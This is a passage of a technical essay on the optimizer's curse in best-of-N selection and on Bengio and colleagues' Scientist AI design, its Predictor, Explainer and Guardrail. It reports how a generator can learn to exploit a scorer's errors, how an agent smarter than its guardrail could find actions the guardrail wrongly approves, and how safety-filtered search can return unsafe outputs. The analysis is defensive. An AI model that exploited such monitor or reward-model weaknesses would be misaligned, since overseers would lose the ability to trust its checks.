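4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the rating, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Training needs only questions and generated answers, with no labels. The penalty takes about as much computation as the rating, and the system can compute both at the same time. The table below gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with the second network trained only on grade-school mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

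| Questions | Rating alone | Penalty alone | Rating minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

At N = 512, the penalty adds 9.6 percentage points on the grade-school problems and removes most of the decline. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model. This is evidence that the reward model was poor, and its choices on the mixed reasoning questions were almost always wrong by N = 512. It also shows that a fixed penalty can be too weak when the scorer is very bad, and a designer without true scores has no obvious way to notice this.

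Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but unexpectedly led to worse selections, apparently because they also predicted it well for unusual answers. Predicting the activity of a random network instead gave much smaller gains, with a final accuracy of 74.9 percent compared with 81.0 percent for the reward model's activity at the same strength.

Some of the improvement from the penalty may come from enforcing a format, which is useful on a benchmark but doesn't require any judgment of the reasoning. For a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first.

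In a search over theories, a penalty on unfamiliar candidates may also lower the score of a correct new theory. The penalty makes sense if unfamiliar candidates are more likely to be overrated than excellent. That is a reasonable assumption for school mathematics, where good answers look alike, but much less so for discoveries. The penalty also doesn't lower the scores of familiar theories that are wrong.

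### Combining scorers

Another way to find doubtful ratings is to train several scorers and see where they disagree. The system can then use the average of their ratings, the average minus a multiple of their spread, or the lowest rating. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that the last two methods practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, because their members tend to share errors.

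In the normal-error model, averaging several scorers helps much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each scorer's errors are as variable as the true scores, and the system picks the candidate with the highest average rating out of 10,000. With one scorer, the winner's true score averages 2.72, compared with 3.85 for a perfect scorer. Using five scorers raises the average to 3.51 if their errors are independent, but only to 3.04 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of scorers would reach only 3.14.

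Taking the lowest rating from several scorers works well against large errors, provided that the scorers make different ones. If each of five scorers independently overrates one candidate in 1,000, the chance that all five overrate the same one is one in a million billion. If instead a tenth of the errors are common to all five, they will all overrate one candidate in 10,000, and a search of 10,000 candidates will return a spurious winner about 63 percent of the time. A single scorer reaches that failure rate at N = 1,000, so the ensemble allows a search about ten times as large at the same risk, but requires five times as much scoring per candidate. Taking the lowest rating also rejects a good theory if any one scorer underrates it.

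The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors when they learn from the same data or start from the same pretrained network. A designer can measure how correlated the errors are only by comparing the members' ratings with true scores.

### Scoring the winner again

A researcher can save the extra scorer for the winner instead of using it throughout the search. In the normal-error model, the winner of a search over 10,000 candidates has an average rating of 5.45. A second scorer whose errors are independent of the first scorer's would rate it 2.72 on average, which is its average true score. The drop estimates how much the first scorer overstates the winner's score, but a single rating is too noisy to rely on, so the estimate should come from many searches.

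Re-scoring only the winner corrects its rating but doesn't change which candidate wins. Re-scoring a shortlist can improve the choice. If the second scorer rates just the top 100 of 10,000 candidates and the system picks the one with the highest average of the two ratings, the winner's true score rises to about 3.1. Using both scorers on all 10,000 would barely raise it further, because the candidate with the highest average is on the shortlist more than nine times in ten. Since the second scorer rates only 100 candidates, it could be an expensive one, such as a laboratory test.

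The winner's second rating is now inflated too, because the system used it to choose. An unbiased estimate of the winner's quality needs a third scoring that wasn't used in the selection. The same bias builds up gradually when a team keeps searching until a winner passes the final check. If a check wrongly accepts 5 percent of spurious theories, and each search produces a new spurious winner, the chance that at least one passes within 20 searches is 64 percent. The team should therefore record how many winners have failed the check.

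As with the control models for molecules, a second scoring can expose only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the first.

The number of checks needed also depends heavily on which candidates are checked. In the test case, a researcher would have to find the true scores of about 3,000 random candidates to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a spurious one. Among candidates in the top 1 percent of ratings, one in ten is spurious, so checking 50 of those gives a 99 percent chance. Those 50 checks would also show whether a rule that picks from the top 1 percent is safe to use.

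### Sampling theories and averaging their predictions

The coin example at the beginning suggested keeping all the theories instead and averaging their predictions, weighted by posterior probability. When nobody can list the theories, a system can sample them in proportion to their posterior probability and take an unweighted average of the sampled theories' predictions. The Scientist AI's Predictor also uses averaging over samples.

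A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network trained to produce such samples. Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain the method in a tutorial. It builds a theory in steps:

1. Start with an empty theory.
2. The network gives a probability to each possible addition, such as a new term in a formula, and the system picks one at random.
3. Repeat until the system picks a special "exit" action, which declares the theory finished.
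4. Calculate the finished theory's reward, which can be any number that isn't negative.
5. Adjust the network so that its chance of producing each theory becomes proportional to that theory's reward.

If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network learns to sample from the posterior. Reinforcement learning without a penalty would push the network toward producing only the theory with the highest reward.

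The network can do the last step without a list of all theories by treating reward as a flow, like water running through pipes. Each unfinished theory must carry as much flow as the finished theories receive through it. If the network builds the coin theories by choosing "fair" or "biased" first, and then 70 or 90 percent heads for a biased coin, the three finished theories are fair, 70 percent and 90 percent, with posteriors of 65, 19 and 16 percent. The "biased" branch must therefore carry 35 percent of the flow, and about 55 percent of that must go to the 70 percent theory. Training adjusts the network until the flow into each unfinished theory matches the flow out of it. If a theory can be built in several orders, the flows from those orders add up.

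A GFlowNet's training data come from the reward function, so the designer can generate as much as the computing budget allows. In the abstract of a talk, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, Bengio says that the approximation error goes to zero as the network and training time grow. Bengio adds that training has to explore to find separate groups of good theories, since the network can't learn to sample a group it has never visited. The approximation error is the difference between the samples and the reward, so if a learned scorer supplies the reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet reproduces the scorer's mistakes exactly.

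Averaging helps when the scorer's errors are small and independent. Suppose 10,000 theories deserve equal weight, and the errors in their log posteriors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 nat. No theory dominates the average, which is about as reliable as a correctly weighted average of 3,700 theories. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, the equivalent number drops to a few hundred. In both cases, best-of-N would rely on a single overrated theory.

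Large errors are different because a theory's weight grows exponentially with the error in its score. Suppose one theory in 10,000 is overrated and the rest deserve equal weight.

| Overrated by | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.07% |
| 5 nats | 1.5% |
| 10 nats | 69% |
| 15 nats | 99.7% |

At 10 nats, the overrated theory's weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, against 9,999 for all the others together, so it has 69 percent of the total. If it predicts an event with certainty and the others give it a 50 percent chance on average, the combined prediction is 84 percent. In a larger pool with the same proportion of overrated theories, their share of the weight stays at 69 percent, while best-of-N would choose one of them nearly every time. Averaging is therefore a modest improvement. A trained GFlowNet would produce the overrated theory in 69 percent of its samples, although the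 original generator produced it once in 10,000 draws.

An error of 10 nats is plausible for a score summed over observations. If the scorer overestimates each probability under one theory by about 1 percent, that theory's score will be about 10 nats too high after 1,000 observations.

Capping the scores prevents one theory from dominating the total weight. If the system allows no theory to score more than 4 nats above the rest, an overrated theory can have at most 55 times the normal weight, or 0.5 percent of the total. But a theory that really is 10 nats better than its rivals gets the same 0.5 percent. The designer has to decide how large an advantage the scorer can measure reliably, because beyond that cap the system can no longer recognize an outstanding theory from its score.

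### What the designer has to know

All these rules replace trust in individual ratings with some assumption about the errors as a group.

| Rule | What the designer needs to know or assume | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | A limit on the scores, and true scores for tuning | Calibration |
| Random pick from the top | Roughly how common gross errors are | Giving up the highest-rated candidates |
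| Huang and colleagues' rule | The scorer's typical error, and the coverage | More candidates |
| Familiarity penalty | That overrated candidates look unusual | A second network |
| Several scorers | How far their errors are shared | Scoring every candidate several times |
| Scoring again | That the new scoring has different errors | A reserved scorer or test |
| Posterior averaging | How far a theory can be overrated | Training a sampler |

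The rules can be combined. A system could draw 10,000 theories, use several scorers to choose the top 100, and test a random ten of those in experiments. Its protection against scorer errors would depend mainly on how different the scorers and the experiments are from one another, since any error they share passes through every stage.

Suppose a scientific field has accepted a false result for decades. A generator trained on the field's papers builds the result into a third of its theories, and every scorer trained on those papers overrates the theories that contain it. These theories look familiar, so the penalty doesn't affect them, and the scorers rate them similarly, so the spread is small. Picking at random from the top group doesn't help, because these theories can fill it. Limiting the scores doesn't help either, because a third of the theories can outweigh the rest with only a small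 advantage each. No rule that uses only the candidates, their ratings and the generator's probabilities can distinguish this situation from one in which the accepted result is true. Finding the mistake requires comparing the theories' predictions directly with an observation that the false result predicts wrongly.

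## Scientist AI: a free generator judged by a neutral estimator

Like best-of-N, the Scientist AI has one component that proposes ideas and another that rates them. Its basic method is to average over the proposals instead of picking the highest-rated one, which removes much of the danger of an intensive search. But several likely uses would bring selection back.

### The 2025 design

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that explain the data. Each theory is made of statements linked by cause and effect. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Ideally, this probability is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior, as in the coin example. A neural network learns to approximate this average.

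The designers separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how the world works may take far less information than working out the consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. Once the world model has good theories, the system can use them to generate as many practice questions as the available computing power allows, so the designers expect computing power, not real data, to limit the inference machine's accuracy.

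However, practice questions generated from a wrong theory train the inference machine on wrong answers. The inference machine also estimates the likelihoods that determine each theory's weight in the world model. If it overrates a theory, the world model will produce that theory more often, and the inference machine will then train on more of that theory's predictions.

### Tracing a query through the 2026 design

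In the 2026 design, the Explainer proposes a few statements relevant to each question instead of a whole theory of the world, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are.

The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Each record is marked either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as something that somebody said. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward enters the data only as a claim the society made. Whether the claim is true is a latent statement, which the data don't settle directly. When the Predictor has to explain why somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. This trains the Predictor to judge truth in fields where the data contain little except people's claims.

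Suppose a user asks how likely a new drug is to shorten recovery from a lung disease. The system could work out an answer as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a latent statement, "The drug reduces inflammation in the lungs."
2. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 60 percent.
3. The system draws a truth value at random, so it treats the statement as true 60 percent of the time and false otherwise.
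4. The Predictor estimates the chance of a shorter recovery given that truth value. It says 70 percent if the statement is true and 20 percent if it is false.
5. The system repeats these steps with new draws and other statements, and returns the average.

With this one statement, the average approaches 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50 percent. This is a Monte Carlo average, which approximates a sum over many possibilities by randomly sampling some of them. A system that looked for the explanation most favourable to the drug would return 70 percent. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking, which can be incoherent and tends to fail on unfamiliar questions.

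Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all the past data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them.

### How much the Explainer can change

The Explainer chooses which statements to consider, but it can't make the system accept them. If it proposes "The drug cures every lung disease" and the Predictor gives it a probability of 1 percent, the system treats the statement as false 99 times in 100, so the answer hardly changes.

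If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, no proposal from the Explainer could change the long-run average, because by the law of total probability, averaging over whether a statement is true or false gives the same answer as leaving the statement out. At worst, a proposal would waste computing time.

The Explainer is useful only because real networks are not perfectly consistent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch that makes the Predictor more confident in a mathematical conjecture. Suppose the Predictor initially gives the conjecture a 10 percent chance. The Explainer then proposes a proof sketch, which the Predictor considers 90 percent likely to be sound. If the sketch is sound, the conjecture is certainly true, and if not, its probability is still 10 percent, so the Predictor's new estimate is 91 percent. This is a great improvement if the sketch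 is sound, but a serious error if the Predictor has missed a gap in it.

Averaging limits the effect of an occasional error of this kind. Suppose the conjecture is false and the Explainer writes 100 sketches. The Predictor misses the gap in one sketch and raises the conjecture's probability to 91 percent, while the other 99 sketches leave it at 10 percent. Averaging gives about 11 percent, whereas choosing the most convincing sketch would give 91 percent.

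But the average would also be 11 percent if the conjecture were true and one of the 100 sketches were sound. The system's answer would barely change even though it had found a proof. Anyone using the system to make discoveries would want to see the best sketch, and so would be tempted to replace the average with a maximum.

Another solution is to train the Explainer to write good sketches more often. If the training instead taught it to leave gaps that the Predictor misses, and half of its sketches had such gaps, the average for a false conjecture would rise to about 50 percent. Averaging protects much less against a generator that has learned to produce what the scorer overrates than against one that is sometimes wrong.

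Much therefore depends on how the Explainer is trained. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe it as a trained model that proposes relevant statements, but they don't give its training objective. They do say that any learned component that chooses tools, such as searches or simulations, should count as successful only if it improves the Predictor's training objective. A similar rule for the Explainer would reward statements that help predict the data. False explanations that fit the data could still earn a reward, but the data would at least constrain them.

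The reward suggested in the 2025 design favors short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. That seems riskier, because an explanation that makes the Predictor wrongly certain reduces uncertainty just as much as one that makes it rightly certain. An Explainer trained as a GFlowNet would still often produce such misleading explanations, because they earn a high reward.

### Trusted verifiers and learned estimators

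In a March 2026 essay, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that "only the estimator of conditional probabilities must be a paragon of neutrality." They compare the generator to a powerful but untrusted prover in the theory of computation, and the estimator to a limited but trustworthy verifier, which can make good use of the prover's help without trusting it. They also compare the estimator to a court that judges charges brought by the police.

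The comparison with provers works only if the verifier is sound. Whatever the prover writes, a sound verifier has at most a small, known chance of accepting a false claim. For example, some proof formats let a verifier read just a few randomly chosen places and still reject any attempted proof of a false claim at least half the time. Forty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a trillion. The prover can't prepare for the checks, because the verifier chooses the places after the prover has finished writing. Even a prover that submitted a million false proofs would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting any accepted.

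A learned estimator has no such guarantee. At best, it is accurate on most inputs of the kind it will receive in use. Its mistakes also depend on the input, not on fresh random choices. If the Predictor misses the gap in a proof sketch, querying it forty times will repeat the mistake. A generator that finds such a sketch can reuse it whenever the same conjecture comes up.

Selection still favours the theories that a neutral estimator overrates, even though the estimator's errors don't serve any goal. The essay itself lists reward models among related designs, along with actor-critic systems, in which one network learns to choose actions that another network rates highly.

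Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and corrections for finite data and computing power from their 2026 argument. This is reasonable for a first theoretical paper, but it leaves out the conditions under which intensive search does the most harm. A generator that has learned the Predictor's weaknesses will in effect produce adversarial queries, even if nobody intends an attack.

Bengio acknowledges a closely related problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If developers train an agent separately from the guardrail that checks its actions, and the agent is much smarter than the guardrail, it could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio compares this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a language model's safety training. The same could happen with a capable Explainer and a weaker Predictor, so it doesn't seem enough to design only the estimator carefully.

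### Epistemic caution

The 2026 paper's main protection against overrated answers is a property that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution. It means that the Predictor is rarely confident about something when the exact posterior is not. They choose a level ρ between 0 and 1, and count a query as a failure in two cases:

- The Predictor's probability is above 1 − ρ/2, but the exact posterior is below 1 − ρ.
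- The Predictor's probability is below ρ/2, but the exact posterior is above ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if it assigns a probability above 95 percent when the posterior is below 90 percent, or a probability below 5 percent when the posterior is above 10 percent. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries received in use on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

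The proof assumes that the Predictor's error on these queries is at most δ, except on a share of them that goes to zero, and that δ also goes to zero with more training. Every failure involves an error greater than ρ/2, which is 0.05 in the example. Once δ is below ρ/2, every failure must therefore belong to the share that goes to zero. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the important question is whether they are true.

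Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains the same idea with a system that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The system might answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out, but people can trust its confident "true" and "false" answers, at least in the limit of infinite data and computing power. Since most important questions have uncertain answers, a user would instead ask whether the posterior probability of an event lies between, say, 90 and 95 percent. The claim that it does is either true or false, even before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

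Bengio and colleagues caution that their guarantee is distributional, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare these queries to the untested conditions in which a well-established scientific theory turns out to be wrong.

A long search is likely to run into such failures, as with the rare gross errors described earlier. If the Predictor wrongly favours one theory in 10,000 with confidence, then 20,000 independent draws have an 86 percent chance of including at least one overrated theory, and that theory may well get the highest rating.

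The guarantee's assumption is about whatever queries the system selects when it runs, including those from a search. It protects the user only if it also holds for the winning theories considered separately. A search of 20,000 theories produces 20,000 ratings but only one winner, so the Predictor could be overconfident on just one rating in 10,000 and still be overconfident about most of the winners.

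That is a much stronger assumption, because the winners depend on the Predictor's errors. Further training may correct the errors that the search currently finds, but the search may then find different ones. The paper assumes a single distribution of queries throughout training, so its assumption doesn't cover a search whose choices change with the Predictor.

The guarantee is also weak for theories with very small probabilities, which include most detailed theories. Suppose a theory should have a probability of one in a billion, and the Predictor gives it one in 100,000. Both numbers are so close to zero that the difference, less than 0.00001, doesn't count as a failure. But the Predictor has overrated the theory by a factor of 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which could easily put it at the top of a ranking. Training might not correct the error either, since it adds only about 0.00001 nats to the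 usual logarithmic loss.

A system could make such errors easier to detect by asking for comparisons, such as "If exactly one of these two theories is true, what is the probability that it is the first?" If the second theory should have a probability of one in 100,000, the correct answer is about 0.01 percent, so an answer of 50 percent would be a large error by any measure. Comparing every pair among 10,000 theories would take about 50 million questions, but a knockout tournament would take only 9,999.

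### Where selection enters

Selection can enter the design when the Explainer is trained on the Predictor's responses, and also when a user asks for the best theory. A drug company can't base an experiment on the average of 10,000 theories, so it might ask the system for the most probable one. The Scaffold would then generate many theories and return the one the Predictor rates highest. This is ordinary best-of-N, with an estimated posterior as the proxy score.

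Users can do the same kind of search by hand. A researcher who dislikes an answer may reword the question until the Predictor gives a more confident one. If 1,000 researchers each try 20 wordings, the Predictor answers 20,000 queries. Rewordings of one question are not independent draws, so the chance of an overconfident answer may be lower than the earlier 86 percent. But the researchers may also learn from each other which wordings get more confident answers.

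Choosing experiments involves selection too. In the 2025 design, one network would learn to estimate how much an experiment would reveal about competing theories, and another would learn to propose experiments with high estimates. The second network would tend to propose experiments whose value the first one overestimates. This is less worrying than the same error in selecting theories, because people would run the experiments and find out how much they learned. The main harm would be wasted experiments, as long as a separate check had ruled out dangerous ones.

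When a prediction affects what it predicts, more than one answer may be correct. Suppose depositors stay calm if the system publishes a 5 percent chance of a bank run, but panic if it publishes 90 percent. Either forecast could be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold choose between such forecasts by explicit, audited criteria, such as lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast.

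The scorer's errors have little chance to affect a choice between two forecasts. But the 2026 requirement also covers choices among any number of internally consistent outputs. The criteria it allows include the Predictor's training objective, its calibration on the dataset and its results on a fixed set of tests. Even if all of these are explicit and audited, a long enough search can still find outputs that do well on them by exploiting their flaws.

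Using the Predictor to choose actions would be the most direct form of selection. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer for 80,000 Hours, recalls an earlier criticism that the Predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. A developer could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then choose the action with the highest probability. Bengio answers that LawZero now plans to build an agent from questions like these, with training meant to preserve the safety guarantees. If so, maximizing the Predictor's estimates will be part of the research programme, not just a way to misuse it. An agent that considers 20,000 plans is as likely to encounter an overrated one as a scientist who considers 20,000 theories.

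### The replies

According to Bengio and colleagues, an argument that only looks convincing would have to break the rules of probability somewhere, and training penalizes such inconsistencies. Code can also check for some of them directly. A theory can't be more probable than something it implies, so if the Predictor gives a theory 80 percent and one of its consequences 50 percent, at least one number must be wrong. No one needs to know the truth to run this check, and it would probably catch many isolated errors.

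It would be less effective against small errors that build up. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each of which deserves a probability of 93 percent if the earlier steps hold. The whole argument then has a 48 percent chance of being sound. If the Predictor gives each step 98 percent instead, it will give the whole argument 82 percent. These probabilities are consistent with one another, and no single step looks badly overrated. Longer arguments would allow a larger total error, so a search over arguments may favour them unless something penalizes length.

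Consistency checks also assume that the Predictor and its users interpret statements in the same way. Bengio said after the 2025 talk that the meaning of a latent statement might drift during training, and that this was hard to rule out completely. The proposed remedy is to test whether the Predictor's interpretations match those of an ordinary language model. These tests would need to include statements chosen by a search. A theory could get a high rating because the Predictor interprets it in an unusual way, and a random sample might miss such cases.

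More computing power should make the Predictor more accurate. If it reduced the rate of overrated theories from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the chance that a search of 20,000 theories includes an overrated one would fall from 86 to 18 percent. But a developer with more computing power may also want to search more theories, and with 200,000 the chance would be 86 percent again.

It might be better to use extra computing power to train the Predictor on the queries that searches select. The exact posterior is defined for any query with a consistent premise, so in principle this training needs no new human labels, which is an advantage over reward models. But the training would have to continue as searches found new errors, and it could correct only the Predictor's errors in approximating the posterior. If the data and the prior favour a false theory, the exact posterior will too.

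A related objection to the whole design, that a system can't learn what causes what from fixed data without acting on the world, is too strong. The data can include the results of past experiments, and general assumptions also help, such as that causes come before their effects. But when the existing data can't distinguish between two theories, more computation won't either. A Predictor that worked properly would remain uncertain, and people would have to run a new experiment.

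Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin for decisions that depend on a threshold. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.03 on 99.9 percent of queries, a user who needs a posterior above 0.90 could require an estimate above 0.93. This works well for an ordinary query, but in a search over 1,000 theories there is a 63 percent chance that at least one estimate has an error larger than the margin, and a theory with a large overestimate is more likely to win. The designer therefore needs to measure the errors of winning theories and set the margin from those.

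In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says the Predictor would also estimate a confidence interval around each probability and could reject questions on which its answer is unreliable. Suppose these rejections catch 99 of every 100 overrated theories. One theory in a million is then overrated and undetected, so a search of 20,000 theories has a 2 percent chance of including one. The search would have to cover 2 million theories for the chance to return to 86 percent.

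Allowing a search 100 times as long at the same risk is a substantial benefit. But the confidence interval is also a learned estimate, so a generator trained to avoid rejection may learn to produce theories for which both the probability and the interval are wrong. Like the penalty on unfamiliar candidates, abstention could reject a correct new theory. Abstention seems to be only part of the intended solution, since Bengio said that developers will ultimately have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail's errors. He mentioned having plans for this but did not describe them.

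### What explicit search gains

Putting the search in code makes the effects of the Predictor's errors much easier to measure and control, though it doesn't make the Predictor more accurate. One reason is that a designer can see and limit the number of candidates, which isn't possible when the search happens inside a network's weights. If tests suggest that the Predictor overrates one theory in 10,000, a designer who wants at most a 5 percent chance of including such a theory can limit the search to about 500 candidates.

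The code can also record every candidate and its rating, including the rejected ones. An auditor with a log of 10,000 theories could divide them into 1,000 batches of 10, then 100 batches of 100, then 10 batches of 1,000. For each batch size, the auditor could experimentally test the predictions of the winners from ten batches. If the winners from batches of 1,000 did worse than those from batches of 100, a search through 1,000 theories would be too long. These 30 tests would give only a rough answer, but they would be enough to detect a severe decline.

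Freezing the Predictor's weights during the search also helps. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so an auditor can repeat any query and get the same rating, apart from sampling noise when the Explainer is involved. Error rates measured in an earlier test still apply, as long as the mix of queries hasn't changed. If the Predictor and the generator were training together, both could have changed since that test.

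A generator can learn a frozen scorer's mistakes, so the developer could also freeze the Explainer, and measure the winning hypotheses again after retraining either the Explainer or the scorer.

Even then, the number of visible candidates may understate the amount of search. The Explainer is itself a trained network, and it may generate and discard many ideas internally before it outputs one. The 2026 requirement for explicit criteria covers the Scaffold's choices, not those made inside the Explainer's weights. The design moves the search out of the Predictor, but some of it may still happen inside a neural network.

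A developer could estimate the size of this hidden search by keeping a copy of the Explainer from before its training against the Predictor. Suppose a typical proposal from the trained Explainer gets the same rating as the best of 100 proposals from the early copy. A search that records ten candidates may then select about as hard as a search over 1,000 proposals from the early copy. The higher ratings might reflect better ideas or better exploitation of the Predictor's errors, and the auditor would need to compare them with true scores to tell which. Even without true scores, the auditor would know that a limit of ten candidates is much less strict than it appears.

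## Searching against an estimate of harm

The Scientist AI's Predictor also estimates how much harm an answer would do, so the Scaffold can search for answers that look safe. Such a search favours answers whose danger the Predictor underestimates. This is the optimizer's curse applied to minimization. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that the decision with the lowest estimated loss tends to have a greater loss than estimated.

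### The Guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harmful event with and without the release. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the Guardrail withholds it and the user gets a "no prediction" symbol. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, but also a 30 percent chance of harm if the user learns this, so the system withholds the answer.

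The rule compares log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

The Guardrail therefore depends on ratios between very small probabilities. Epistemic caution gives little protection there, as with detailed theories. A Predictor could miss a rise in the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 1,000 without its error counting as a failure. Bengio and colleagues do, however, require that a non-negligible share of the training queries concern harm.

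A limit on each answer doesn't limit the total risk. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by just under 0.1, and the increases add up, a one-in-a-million risk grows to about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment. They assume that a Guardrail using the exact posterior would stay below this threshold, but they don't derive this from the per-answer limit.

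### Choosing the least harmful candidate

The 2026 requirement for explicit selection criteria (Requirement 5.19) also lets the Scaffold prefer the candidate with the lowest predicted harm. Similarly, in the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues proposed that the guardrail point towards the safest choice if some interpretations of a safety rule suggest harm.

Suppose the Scaffold has ten candidate outputs, and the Predictor badly underestimates the danger of one of them, J.

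| Candidate | Actual chance of harm | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| D | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| E | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| F | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| G | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| H | 2% | 3% |
| I | 5% | 4% |
| J | 10% | 0.05% |

If the Scaffold takes the candidate with the lowest prediction, it gets J, which has a 10 percent chance of harm. If it instead picks at random among the eight candidates with predictions below 1 percent, the chance of harm averages 1.5 percent. Without J, taking the lowest prediction would be safer, because it would return B, which has a 0.2 percent chance of harm, while a random pick would average 0.33 percent. Picking at random is safer overall if more than about 1.5 percent of such lists contain a candidate like J.

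Longer lists make the difference much larger. If one candidate in 1,000 is like J, taking the lowest prediction from a list of 1,000 returns a candidate like J 63 percent of the time. If 70 percent of candidates pass the threshold, a random pick from those that pass is like J only 0.14 percent of the time, however long the list. But a very strict threshold is also a form of hard selection. If only three candidates in 1,000 pass and one of them is like J, a third of the released outputs are dangerous.

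### Filtering for safety, then choosing the most useful

Few users would want a random acceptable answer, so a more natural design discards the candidates that look dangerous and returns the most useful of the rest, as judged by another scorer. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that this design can return an unsafe output even if both scorers are accurate on average. In their simplest case, one output in 10,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and has the highest usefulness score. The filter's typical error can be as low as 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a search of 30,000 candidates returns an unsafe output 95 percent of the time.

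They also show how much a gentler choice helps. Let κ be the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter, and let C be the coverage defined earlier, here measured relative to a random pick from the outputs that pass. The chance of returning an unsafe output differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

A random pick has C = 1, so its risk is exactly κ. If κ is 1 percent and C is 2, the risk is at most 11 percent. For best-of-N among the accepted candidates, C is roughly N/2, so the limit soon becomes useless as N grows. Gentle selection can't remove unsafe outputs that have passed the filter. Wachi and colleagues also note that, with some usefulness scorers, it is no safer than best-of-N.

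Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured missed dangers on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberately added errors predicted their results. In one test, they discarded every sequence that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose from the rest the one that made the most progress on the task. Unsafe choices rose from 95 with five candidates per decision to 161 with all 75. Part of the rise may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, since the five-candidate count leaves those out.

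More candidates still helped slightly overall. When a rule that weighed safety against progress made the choice, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent with the flawed simulators, and to 4.5 percent with an accurate one. The errors therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the possible improvement. With one kind of error, choosing randomly but giving higher-scoring candidates better odds, as in soft best-of-N, lowered the violation rate at 75 candidates from 7.8 to 5.2 percent.

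### Why the designers expect coordinated errors to be rare

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, a Predictor whose own errors combine to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its Guardrail, rather than never answering, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the deployment-wide threshold. They calculate these log-odds using the exact posterior.

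They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

chance of having a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

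If R_shell is one in a billion and training concentrates on dangerous Predictors by a factor C_bad of at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous share within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The argument therefore depends on both quantities being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

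They expect a small R_shell because serious harm usually takes many mistakes in the same direction. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the Guardrail to clear 100 harmful replies per user. If 1 percent of Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

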